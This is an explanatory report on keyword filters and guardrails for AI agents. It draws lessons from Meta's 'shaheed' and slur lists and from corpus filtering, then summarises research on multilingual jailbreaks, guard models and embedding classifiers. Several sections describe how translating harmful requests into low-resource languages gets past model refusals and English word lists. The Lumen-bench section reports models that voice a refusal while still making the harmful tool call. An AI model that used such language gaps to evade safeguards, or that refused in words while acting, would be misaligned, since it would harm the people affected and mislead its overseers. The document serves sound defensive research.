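Meta keeps a confidential list of people and organisations it considers dangerous, drawn partly from US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. Until 2024 it removed any post it found that called a listed person "shaheed", an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr". When Meta (2023) asked the Oversight Board for advice on the rule, it explained that it counted the word as praise because "martyr" is typically positive in English. The rule covered several Arabic forms of the word and the versions borrowed by other languages. One of the Arabic forms, *shahada*, is also an everyday word for a certificate.

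Meta's rule on "shaheed" applied only when a post used the word for someone Meta had designated as dangerous, so it was narrower than a plain keyword filter. But the rule made no exception for news reports or neutral discussion, which Meta otherwise allowed about the same people. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) gives examples of posts Meta would have removed. In one, a resident complains about the state of a road named after a designated person. In another, a human rights defender condemns a government for executing a designated person without trial.

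"Shaheed" can also describe a victim of terrorism or someone who dies in an accident or a war, and it is a first name in some Muslim communities. New Zealand's government used the plural for the people killed in the Christchurch shooting. The Oversight Board found that the blanket rule also encouraged mistaken removals of posts about people who weren't on Meta's list. An accuracy test based only on whether each removal followed the rule would have caught those mistakes but marked the removal of the road complaint as correct.

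Nobody has published a count of the posts removed for "shaheed". Meta estimated that it removed more posts for this word than for any other word or phrase, but said in a footnote that it was relying on its policy experts and reviewers and hadn't run a statistical analysis. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) repeats the estimate as fact. Meta did analyse posts it reviewed over two months in 2021 and 2022, and found that the word accounted for the largest single category of removals under its policy on dangerous people.

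After the Hamas attack of October 2023 and Israel's military response, the Oversight Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts to see how people were using the word. Only two supported Hamas. Nearly all described Palestinian casualties and mentioned no listed person or organisation. The result suggests the word is a poor sign of support for terrorism, but it doesn't test the rule directly, because most of the posts were outside the rule's scope and the researchers couldn't see posts Meta had already removed.

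The Board advised Meta to stop removing posts simply for calling a listed person "shaheed". Such a post would come down only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intent to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack Meta has listed. Even then, news reports, condemnation and neutral discussion should stay up. A minority of members wanted a stricter rule. Some pointed out that terrorist groups do use the word to glorify killers, and others thought there was too little data on either the harm or the mistaken removals to justify a change.

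Meta had also considered checking whether a post was news, debate or condemnation before looking for signs of violence. It told the Board that this would be much harder to build. Judging context for every post would take more human reviewers and produce more errors than looking for a few specific danger signs.

Meta tested the three signals on real posts and in July 2024 agreed to adopt the advice in full, according to its *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024). The Oversight Board then compared March–August 2024 with October 2024–April 2025. The daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views was 19.5% higher in the second period. The new rule probably explains some of the rise, but the war between Israel and Hezbollah escalated between the two periods and would have led more people to write about deaths. The figure also doesn't show how many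 of the extra posts praised terrorists.

### Missing and outdated entries

Meta's lists of slurs have also missed offensive words. The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) concerns an election post by a far-right Polish alliance. The post, which was viewed about 170,000 times, used a word for Black people that the main Polish dictionaries now label as offensive. Ten users reported the post, and Meta left it up.

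Meta had considered adding the word to its Polish list in 2023 but decided against it because the word had historically been neutral and because its resemblance to other words could have led to wrongful removals. A majority of the Board told Meta to add the word, while a minority thought the evidence fell short of Meta's definition of a slur. In its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle*, Meta promised only to assess whether adding it was feasible. Anyone who extends a denylist for tools has to make the same choice about terms that could also match harmless words, such as the German stem that matched both "remove" and "distance".

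Entries can also go out of date. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) discusses "tugeges", a Kikuyu word that spread during Kenya's 2022 elections as an insult to Kikuyu voters. Meta added it to its slur list for Swahili-speaking markets in January 2024. By then, many Kenyans may already have been using it for anyone who follows a politician blindly.

In early 2025, Meta's software removed a comment that used the word in this political sense. The user appealed, and a human moderator upheld the removal because the word was still on the list. Meta took the word off the list that July, after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after the user posted it. How often Meta audits its slur lists depends on its resources and regional expertise.

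### Four languages with few moderation tools

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights organisation, spent 18 months studying content moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. All four are low-resource languages, although Tamil and Kiswahili each have about 80 million speakers. CDT surveyed 562 frequent social media users, interviewed moderators, company staff and users, and held discussions with researchers who build language software. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results.

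| Language | Variation that moderation tools handle badly | Respondents who reported a removal or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | National dialects, Arabic in Latin letters, sentences that mix languages | 41% |
| Kiswahili | Sheng, a fast-changing variety that young adults use, and mixed-language text | 22% |
| Tamil | Regional and spoken forms, Tamil in Latin letters, mixtures with English | 58% |
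| Quechua | Several distinct varieties with few fixed spellings | 42% |

The percentages are weak evidence of a language gap. Respondents reported their own experience, the survey didn't establish whether the removals were mistaken, and it had no comparison group of English speakers. The interviews are more useful because they show how the errors arise.

Gaps arise partly because companies treat all speakers of a language as a single group. Tunisian moderators had to judge posts from the Gulf, in a dialect they knew less well. Teams made up mostly of Kenyans also handled Kiswahili content from Tanzania. The same word may also need different treatment in two countries that share a language. TikTok allowed videos from Kenya, but not from Tanzania, about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant.

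Former Quechua moderators worked with a policy that had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some of the words and concepts it listed as offensive weren't relevant in Quechua. Some harmful Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent, so moderators had no rule for removing them. A translated list of English verbs for a tool filter can have the same two problems.

Companies also lacked suitable software, or didn't use what existed. One social media company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review, which surprised the language researchers Elswah and colleagues consulted. Researchers in these regions had built datasets and lists of local slurs, but few companies adopted them. In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 AI experts about the same four languages and also reported that automated moderation struggles with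 them. The two studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent.

Figures for each language would show how large these gaps are. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report their moderation staff and the accuracy of their automated systems for each official EU language. These languages include Polish but none of the four in the CDT study. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish results by language or region for the classifiers that enforce its policy on dangerous people, and Meta declined. According to SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, Meta also refuses to publish the list of words it bans outright.

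### How users replace listed words

Many users in the CDT study altered spellings, replaced letters or words with symbols, or avoided certain words to get past moderation. Some Quechua speakers who expected a platform to remove a post in Spanish wrote it in Quechua instead, because they had found that posts in Quechua often went unmoderated.

These accounts describe what people tried, but the researchers didn't measure how often it worked. Tamil speakers who used such methods still reported inconsistent removals and repeated suspensions.

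Many of these users wanted to discuss politics or the war in Gaza and thought that platforms were removing legitimate posts. False blocks can therefore lead to later misses, because people with harmless intentions learn to avoid the listed words. The new spellings are often missing from classifiers' training data, so classifiers misclassify them too. Something similar could happen inside a company if a developer's harmless `list_deleted_items` keeps triggering a filter. The developer has a reason to rename it, and may then choose unlisted words for tools that do delete things.

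### The word list behind a training corpus

A word list can also treat speakers of one language unequally. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that researchers have used to train language models. Its creators discarded every page containing any word from a public list of obscene terms, originally used to keep those terms out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this step to see what the list had removed.

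The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion words and punctuation marks (21%). The average removed page was therefore more than three times as long as the average remaining page. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word, which probably explains much of the difference. A filter that searches an agent's entire script or document for forbidden words will tend to block long arguments for the same reason.

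Dodge and colleagues then grouped 100,000 of the discarded pages by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

| Variety of English | Share of pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The exact rates are uncertain because a model trained on tweets assigned each page to a language variety, and web pages differ from tweets. But the gap is large enough that classification errors alone seem unlikely to explain it. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of 50 such pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. They advised against using word lists to build training data, partly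 because people can write hateful or obscene text without using any listed word.

At least one later corpus identified adult pages by web address instead of with a word list. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR 22.01, which uses a list of about 3.7 million web addresses and domains. The list comes from software that schools use to control internet access, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week.

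Filtering by site address avoids the vocabulary problem because an address is the same whatever language the page is in, much as a security identifier is for a Windows group. A medical page that contains a word from a word list is kept unless its site is on the site list. But someone has to find a site before it can be listed, and sites in less common languages may be easier to overlook.

### What carries over to agents

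A company can list every tool its agents can call, whereas Meta has to judge whatever billions of people write. At 15 minutes per tool, one person would need 50 hours to check what 200 tools do. The answers would also be more definite than judgments about words. Whether "shaheed" is praise depends on who is writing and about whom, but `eliminar_cliente` deletes a customer no matter who calls it, and a team can confirm this by running the tool on test data.

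Altered spellings also matter less for tool names, because a call to a misspelt tool name fails, while readers can still understand a misspelt word. Free-text arguments and shell commands lack this protection, so moderation is a better guide to filters on those than to filters on tool names.

The consequences of errors differ too. Meta could restore the Kenyan comment, but a company can't recover a deleted database that has no backup. Blocking a harmless call usually causes a delay or an approval prompt. The Board accepted that some praise of terrorists might stay up, because the old rule was suppressing so much legitimate speech. That reasoning doesn't justify letting more irreversible deletions through.

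Keyword guardrails for agents also have missing entries, but these are easier to fix inside a company, where the team can ask the people who named the tools.

The remedy for "shaheed" can also work for ambiguous trade words. A filter could block `reset` only when the call's target is a live database, just as Meta now looks for a weapon or a listed attack alongside "shaheed". Some experts suggested to the Board that the word should only send a post to a reviewer, which in an agent system would be an ask rule. The Kenyan appeal shows one way this can fail, because a reviewer who knows only that a word is on the list will repeat the list's mistakes. The ask rule's prompt should therefore explain what the tool does.

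A list of tool names goes out of date when somebody updates the software, whereas slurs change meaning as people use them, often without the platform noticing. A team can compare the tool definitions before and after each update and review the differences, but a change like the delay that Railway added to `volumeDelete` may not show up in the definitions.

The Oversight Board also criticised Meta for measuring accuracy across a whole policy area, which could hide poor results for a single word. Meta has since begun to measure accuracy for separate types of violation. An agent filter's overall score can hide a language gap in the same way. Suppose 95% of a company's destructive calls use English names and 5% use Spanish ones. A filter that stops 99% of the English calls and none of the Spanish ones would still stop 94% overall.

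## Multilingual jailbreaks and the agent's own refusals

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, so a keyword filter is usually the second safeguard. A model that refuses makes no tool call for the filter to check, so gaps in an English word list would matter less if models refused equally well in every language. But refusals also weaken in some languages. Researchers use the term "multilingual jailbreak" for cases where a model refuses a harmful request in English but carries it out in another language.

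Refusals protect mainly against misuse. In many accidents the user's request is harmless, like the request to tidy up old branches, so the model has nothing to refuse.

### Why refusals transfer unevenly

In pre-training, a model learns from a huge collection of text in many languages. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, mostly in English, that show which requests to refuse. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, trace multilingual jailbreaks to this difference between the two stages. A model may understand a request in Bengali but have seen few examples of refusals in Bengali.

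Some of a model's English safety training carries over to other languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), GPT-4 refused 99.2% of harmful requests translated into Italian, about the same as in English, but 17% of those translated into Zulu. The paper calls this mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model's abilities extend to a language but its safety training doesn't.

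Developers still do most of their safety work in English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, reports that safety training rarely covers other languages, and then only a few that have plenty of available text. According to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026), safety work in other languages often comes later, relies on translated data, and involves fewer human raters and less adversarial testing.

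This explanation is plausible, but outside researchers can't test it directly without knowing how much safety training a model received in each language. Yong and colleagues showed that GPT-4's refusals failed in some languages, and left it to later work to explain why.

### The first measurements

Yong and colleagues machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and sent them to GPT-4. They translated its answers back into English, and people labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal or unclear.

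| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The study's best-known figure, 79%, is higher than any rate in the table. It is the share of requests for which GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). This measure suits an attacker who can try several languages, but it overstates the risk from someone who asks once in Zulu.

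A low rate of harmful answers can be misleading. GPT-4 gave fewer harmful answers in Hmong than in Zulu, but it also refused less often. Most of its Hmong answers were unclear. For example, some only identified the language or translated the request.

Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.63% in English to 28.25% in Bengali, and GPT-4's from 0.95% to 12.7%. Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4 and got similar results for Bengali (12.7% and 13.3%), although they used different requests and translation methods. Bad machine translation is therefore unlikely to explain the higher rate in Bengali.

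Deng and colleagues also had the model generate safety examples in several languages and then fine-tuned ChatGPT on them. This lowered the rate of unsafe answers, but they found a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

### What newer tests cover

Newer evaluations test much stronger models but often omit the languages where refusals were weakest. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers 18 languages. These include Czech and Swedish but not Bengali or Swahili, which have far more speakers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

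The gap can look small or large depending on the models and languages tested. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Multilingual LLM Evaluations of 6,000 Prompts Advance Global Model Safety* summarises a test in ten languages where safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker outside English. Unkad Labs, which tests models in Somali, found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, refused 97% of harmful requests in English but 7% in Somali. Gemma 2 9B, another small model, fell from 97% to 59%. These figures come from 100 requests per language and count only refusals, so an incoherent Somali answer would lower the score as much as a harmful one.

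All of these tests score text. An agent can also act, and two studies from October 2026 measured how language affects its tool calls.

### Harmful actions in five languages

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) wrote 108 workplace requests in Portuguese that were clearly wrong, such as setting a recruitment filter to show only men. An LLM translated them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. Each request had six versions, five of which added a sentence of social pressure, such as a claim that the legal department had already approved it. The researchers also used two system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The ethical prompt included an instruction to refuse harmful requests, which the neutral prompt omitted.

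Testing 30 models brought the total to 194,400 trials (108 × 5 × 6 × 2 × 30). Each model had 21 simulated office tools. An LLM judge read the request, the answer and the tool calls, then decided whether the calls carried out the harm.

The researchers compared each model's rate of harmful actions in English with its rate in the other languages, so that a few very unsafe models couldn't determine the result. The table shows how many models did worse than in English, how many did better, and how many did the same.

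| Language | Ethical prompt: worse / better / same | Statistically supported? | Neutral prompt: worse / better / same | Statistically supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14 / 4 / 12 | Yes (p = 0.006) | 18 / 8 / 4 | Yes (p = 0.035) |
| Portuguese | 14 / 5 / 11 | Yes (p = 0.007) | 13 / 11 / 6 | No |
| Spanish | 10 / 8 / 12 | No | 22 / 4 / 4 | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| Mandarin | 7 / 9 / 14 | No | 19 / 7 / 4 | No |

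The p-values are adjusted for testing four languages at once. The Mandarin result under the neutral prompt is not statistically significant, although 19 models did worse, because the test also depends on the size of each difference. The Hindi result under the neutral prompt is no longer significant on a subset of 102 scenarios.

Portuguese and Spanish have plenty of training text, so a shortage of it can't be the whole explanation. Translation might be part of it, since no bilingual reviewer systematically checked the translations, and a request that sounds milder in one language could get fewer refusals. Even the requests originally written in Portuguese were compared with English translations.

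The system prompt mattered more than the language. Across all models and languages, the rate of harmful actions was 2.76% with the ethical prompt and 13.64% with the neutral one. In a regression that held the other factors constant, the neutral prompt multiplied the odds of a harmful action by about 11, and using Hindi instead of English multiplied them by 2.7. If an agent has no instruction to refuse harmful requests, adding one would probably reduce harmful actions more than closing the language gap would.

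The choice of model also made a large difference. Bonás and colleagues grouped the models by price and reported these rates of harmful actions under the ethical prompt.

| Price tier | Models | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Mandarin | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 9 | 0.81% | 0.86% | 1.39% | 7.41% | 8.43% |
| Low | 7 | 2.67% | 4.14% | 3.28% | 2.25% | 5.62% |
| Mid | 8 | 2.14% | 2.95% | 2.87% | 0.98% | 5.67% |
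| Premium | 6 | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Llama 3.1 8B accounts for roughly half of the harmful actions in the budget tier's Hindi figure. It carried out 1.23% of the English requests and 40.22% of the Hindi ones. The premium tier's 0.03% is a single harmful action in almost 4,000 trials. Price doesn't guarantee safety, and some cheap models also did well. Gemma-4-31B, in the low tier, took harmful actions in 0.23% of all its trials.

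GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 took no harmful actions in any language under either prompt. A model that never acts would get the same score, so the researchers also gave every model 110 trials of legitimate tasks. Gemini completed all of them, which shows that a model can do every legitimate task in the set without carrying out the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 completed 87 and Claude Haiku completed 61.

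These zeros come from plain requests, some with an added sentence of pressure, in five widely used languages. They don't show how the same models handle a determined attacker or a request in Igbo.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A guardrail that checks only the model's text can classify a harmful action as a refusal. Among the 16,822 trials in which a model made a substantive tool call, the judge found that 8.57% combined a harmful call with a refusal or objection in the text. Under the ethical prompt, the share was 7.93% in English, 22.39% in Hindi and 40.00% in Mandarin. The Mandarin figure mostly reflects one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which produced 218 of the 268 cases.

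The exact rates are uncertain. A Portuguese-speaking author checked 83 Portuguese cases and agreed with 14 of the 21 that the judge had put in this category. No person checked the Hindi or Mandarin labels.

A filter on tool calls ignores the text and so avoids this mistake, but it still has to recognise the call. Bonás and colleagues gave most of their tools neutral names, since a model could refuse to use a tool called `discriminate_candidates` just because of its name. A discriminatory search went through `process_candidate`, which recruiters also use for legitimate searches. A keyword filter would have to find the problem in the arguments, though it would do better with `delete_file`, another of the 21 tools.

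### When a low harm score is not a refusal

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) included languages with much less text available. It tested ten models on 296 harmful requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Each request contained a link to a web page that would help with the harmful task. The model could refuse at once, or fetch the page and then decide how to answer. The system prompt, the tool's definition and the page stayed in English.

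On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the non-English requests. Every model had a higher average for non-English requests.

| Models | Language of request | Fetched the page | Harmful answers after fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | English | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| | Chinese and Hindi | 75.6% | 58.4% |
| | The other four | 92.1% | 52.7% |
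| Two larger open models | English | 33.1% | 56.0% |
| | Chinese and Hindi | 41.0% | 64.2% |
| | The other four | 39.9% | 62.8% |
| Four closed models | English | 39.1% | 46.5% |
| | Chinese and Hindi | 43.7% | 67.2% |
| | The other four | 70.9% | 60.7% |

Fetching a page does no harm by itself, and a model might use tools more often in other languages. To test this, the researchers replaced the harmful requests with harmless requests for a summary. The closed models fetched the page for about 95% of these in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so the models were much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo.

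The closed models also fetched more pages for non-English requests than for English ones when the request contained no link and they had to choose an address themselves. Across the whole process, the share of harmful requests that ended in a harmful answer was 17.7% in English and between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages.

The small open models gave harmful answers less often outside English, which makes them look safer in the last column, but they often hadn't understood the request. When asked to summarise its goal, they succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests and for between 10.0% and 48.4% of those in the four languages with the least text.

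An LLM then sorted the answers that the first judge had scored as not harmful. For the small models, 70.1% of the English answers in this group were refusals, compared with 27.3% of the Igbo answers. Most of the other Igbo answers were unusable, for example because the model had misunderstood the task. No person checked this sorting, but it fits the results of the summary test.

Misunderstanding harmful requests is poor protection, because a developer who improves a model's Igbo without also improving its refusals could make it more dangerous. Misunderstandings also cause wrong tool calls, which a test of harmful answers wouldn't necessarily count.

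The models in this study are older than today's leading ones. The closed models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the small open ones came from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Newer models may refuse more consistently, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how current agents behave.

Claude Haiku 4.5's results in the two studies show how much the choice of languages matters. It took no harmful actions in *Lumen-bench*, which covered five major languages. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, it fetched the page for 21.3% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Hindi and 77.4% in Igbo. Multiplying these figures by its rate of harmful answers gives about 9% of requests ending in a harmful answer in English, 16% in Hindi and 62% in Igbo. The tests differ in other ways, since answering from a web page isn't the same as changing a company's records,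 but safe behavior in five major languages still doesn't guarantee it in Igbo.

Nawal and colleagues also translated the system prompt and the tool's description into the request's language. This raised the rate at which the closed models fetched pages for harmful requests by a further 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points, depending on the language. Developers who translate tool definitions for local users may therefore weaken refusals as well as the filter.

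### Attacks on agents in 12 languages

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated four agent benchmarks into 11 languages, including German, Arabic, Korean and Hindi. Its 805 tasks cover web research, coding, mathematics and security, and the tools stayed in English. In the 400 security tasks, attacks on an agent running GPT-5-mini succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages. With an older model, Qwen-2, the gap was 8.8 percentage points.

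Language had little effect on the coding and mathematics tasks, where most of the input is code or formulas. Hofman and colleagues found larger gaps where more of the input was ordinary language. The pattern is loose because there were only four benchmarks, but it suggests that an office assistant is more exposed than a coding agent.

Translating everything into English first lowered the attack success rate from 47.3% to 40.4%, closing about half of the gap. Letting the agent decide whether to translate lowered it to 43.3%. Native speakers checked a quarter of the benchmark's translations and judged 94.2% of those good enough to answer the question, so poor translation probably explains only part of the difference. Even with a translator in front of the agent, people who use other languages will probably still be less protected than English speakers.

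### When the model and the filter fail in the same language

Teams often use several safeguards so that one might catch what another misses. If a model carries out 5% of harmful requests and a filter misses 20% of harmful calls, 1% get through both, but only if the filter is no more likely than usual to miss the harmful calls that the model fails to refuse. A Hindi request can make both failures more likely, because it may weaken the model's refusal and also put Hindi words into the call, which an English word list won't match.

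Suppose a company's agent runs on Llama 3.1 8B and receives 10,000 harmful requests, 90% in English and 10% in Hindi. The model's rates come from *Lumen-bench*. We assume the filter misses 10% of harmful calls that follow English requests and 100% of those that follow Hindi requests.

| | English | Hindi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that the model carries out | 1.23% | 40.22% | 5.13% |
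| Harmful actions that reach the filter | 111 | 402 | 513 |
| Share that the filter misses (assumed) | 10% | 100% | 19%, averaged over requests |
| Harmful actions that get through | 11 | 402 | 413 |

Multiplying the two averages, 5.13% and 19%, predicts that about 1.0% of the requests will lead to a harmful action. The true figure in this example is 4.1%, more than four times as high. Hindi requests make up a tenth of the total but lead to 97% of the harmful actions.

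With two languages, the error from multiplying averages is

w × (1 − w) × (m₂ − m₁) × (f₂ − f₁)

where w is the second language's share of requests, m₁ and m₂ are the model's rates of harmful actions in the two languages, and f₁ and f₂ are the filter's miss rates. Here it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3899 × 0.9, or about 3.2 percentage points. The error disappears if either the model or the filter works equally well in both languages.

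The average miss rate of 19% is misleading because it gives each request equal weight, including the thousands that the model refuses. The filter checks only the 513 calls that the model makes, and it misses 413 of them, or 81%. A team that tests its filter on an even sample of requests would expect a much lower miss rate.

The effect shrinks if tool names and argument values stay in English. If the filter missed only 10% of the calls that follow Hindi requests, the share of requests leading to harm would fall from 4.1% to 0.5%. If half of those calls contained Hindi words and the filter missed every call that did, the share would be 2.3%.

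A request in another language can still produce a tool call with English arguments. Bonás and colleagues report one case in which Llama 3.1 8B refused an English request to restrict a search to male candidates but complied when asked in Hindi, calling `process_candidate` with the criterion `gender` set to `male`. A filter that checked the criteria for `gender` would have caught this call regardless of the request's language.

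The model and the filter may also perform worst in different languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the most pages for harmful requests written in Igbo, but Luo and colleagues found that models rarely put Igbo words into argument values. So an English filter could still catch many of the harmful calls that the model should have refused.

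## How far semantic classifiers close the language gap

A keyword filter needs separate entries for `delete`, `eliminar` and `削除`. A semantic classifier can treat all three alike, because the language model inside it has learned from text in many languages that people use these words in similar ways. Developers can compare a text with known examples, train a guard model, or translate everything into English before classifying it. Each method can catch synonyms and foreign words that a keyword list misses, but error rates still differ widely between languages. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests on users' requests and models' answers rather than on tool calls.

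### Comparing a text with known examples

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a multilingual embedding model does this across languages. A filter can use embeddings as follows:

1. Compute an embedding for each of a set of known bad examples.
2. Average these embeddings, number by number, to get their centre, or centroid.
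3. Compute the embedding of each new text.
4. Measure how close it is to the centroid.
5. Block the text if the result is above a chosen threshold.

The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

Here q is the new text's embedding, c is the centroid, q · c is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |q| and |c| are their lengths. A result of 1 means q and c point in the same direction.

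Real embeddings often have about a thousand numbers, but this made-up example uses two. Suppose three requests to delete records have the embeddings (0.9, 0.2), (0.8, 0.3) and (1.0, 0.1), so their centroid is (0.9, 0.2). If "eliminar cliente" has the embedding (0.8, 0.3), its similarity to the centroid is 0.99, and a filter with a threshold of 0.72 blocks it. If "list customers" has the embedding (0.3, 0.9), its similarity is 0.51 and it passes. The filter needs no Spanish examples, provided the embedding model places Spanish and English requests with the same meaning close together.

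*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how an English keyword check missed a Swahili refusal during the development of an open guard model. The developers were using LLMs to translate harmful prompts for training and had to discard any output in which the LLM refused. They replaced the keyword check with an embedding check that compared each output with the most similar of 16 standard refusals, rather than with their average. Refusals in other languages had similarity scores between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so a threshold of 0.72 separated them. If the embedding model is unavailable, the system goes back to keyword matching, which would again miss refusals like the Swahili one.

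Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built a filter for a Japanese chatbot about export controls. They averaged the embeddings of 86 permitted questions and refused any query whose similarity to that average was below a threshold. When they translated 34 off-topic queries into English, the filter refused between 79% and 100% of them, depending on the embedding model.

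One of the 100% results came from a filter whose embedding model was trained only on Japanese. That filter may have refused the queries because they were in English, whatever their topic. The tests included no permitted questions in English, so they don't show how many of those the filter would also refuse.

An embedding model that handles a language poorly will probably give text in that language low similarity scores against any set of examples. A filter that allows only text similar to permitted examples would then block too much, while one that blocks only text similar to bad examples would let too much through.

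Individual words can still affect the result. When Rzepka and colleagues added one export-control term to each off-topic Japanese query, the filter with the weakest embedding model refused 79% of them, and with five terms it refused 12%. The strongest model still refused all of them, but usually took about ten times as long to run.

### Training a guard model

Developers make a guard model by fine-tuning a language model trained on text in many languages, using examples labelled safe or unsafe. The guard model either labels each new text or estimates the probability that it is unsafe and blocks it if that probability is above a threshold. The original model represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways across languages, so some of what the guard model learns from English examples also applies to Hindi or Swahili ones.

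In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tested how far this transfer goes. They took the 100 languages used to pre-train the model XLM-R and sorted them into eight groups by how similar their embeddings were. They then chose from each group one or two languages with plenty of text, 13 in all, and fine-tuned the model on safety examples translated into those languages.

The results are F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard blocks) and precision (the share of its blocks that are correct):

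F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across six test sets, the larger version of CREST averaged 86.3 out of 100 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages that were not in its training examples. In a separate experiment, a model fine-tuned only on Hindi scored 86.1 in the related language Sindhi, slightly higher than a model fine-tuned on Sindhi (85.6).

These averages probably understate the language gap. Some test sets, such as StrongREJECT, contain only harmful requests, so a guard that blocked everything would score perfectly on them. On Aegis 2.0, which also includes safe text, the larger version's F1 fell from 85.2 in English to 78.3 in Hausa and 78.0 in Icelandic.

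The non-English versions of all six sets are machine translations, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of naturally collected text, the larger version of CREST scored 56.8, while the best rival scored 76.6. Good results on translated English are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier handles what people write in their own language.

### Translating into English first

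A developer can also translate every text and then use a classifier that works well in English. The English classifier never has to recognise the foreign word, because the translator has already replaced it. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a system of this kind for 132 languages:

1. A language detector splits the text into pieces and identifies the language of each.
2. English text goes straight to the safety model.
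3. A translation model turns other text into English.
4. The safety model writes a short assessment and labels the text safe or unsafe.

The system correctly classified 97.2% of texts in English and 70.4% across all 132 languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to translation failures. Their translator originally covered about 50 languages, and they extended it to more using limited data for each.

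In one example, a user writing in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, described a plan to burn down a local government office. The translation instead mentioned the Gaza Strip, moving an office and damaging a building's foundations. The safety model still labelled the message unsafe, but only because some of the destructive meaning survived translation.

Checking the translations with another model may not help. The *HaloGuard 1.0* developers asked an LLM whether 30 Amharic translations of harmful prompts had kept their meaning. It rejected 29 of them, although manual review and a separate check had found those 29 accurate. The developers then turned off the LLM check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

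Imperfect translation can still be useful. Upadhayay and Behzadan compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, which classifies the original text, in seven languages other than English. X-Guard was more accurate in four, including Hindi (85.0% against 72.8%), but less accurate in French, Italian and Spanish. Its French score of 70.4% is surprisingly low, since French has far more training text available than most of the 132 languages. A team therefore can't assume that a translator works well in every major language.

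### How current guards compare

PolyGuard is a family of guard models for 17 languages, and its test set, PolyGuardPrompts, has become a common multilingual benchmark. The set contains about 29,000 pairs of requests and answers. Most are translations from English, and the rest come from real multilingual conversations. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) collects F1 scores for many current guards, some of which appear below.

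| Guard model | Parameters | Requests | Answers |
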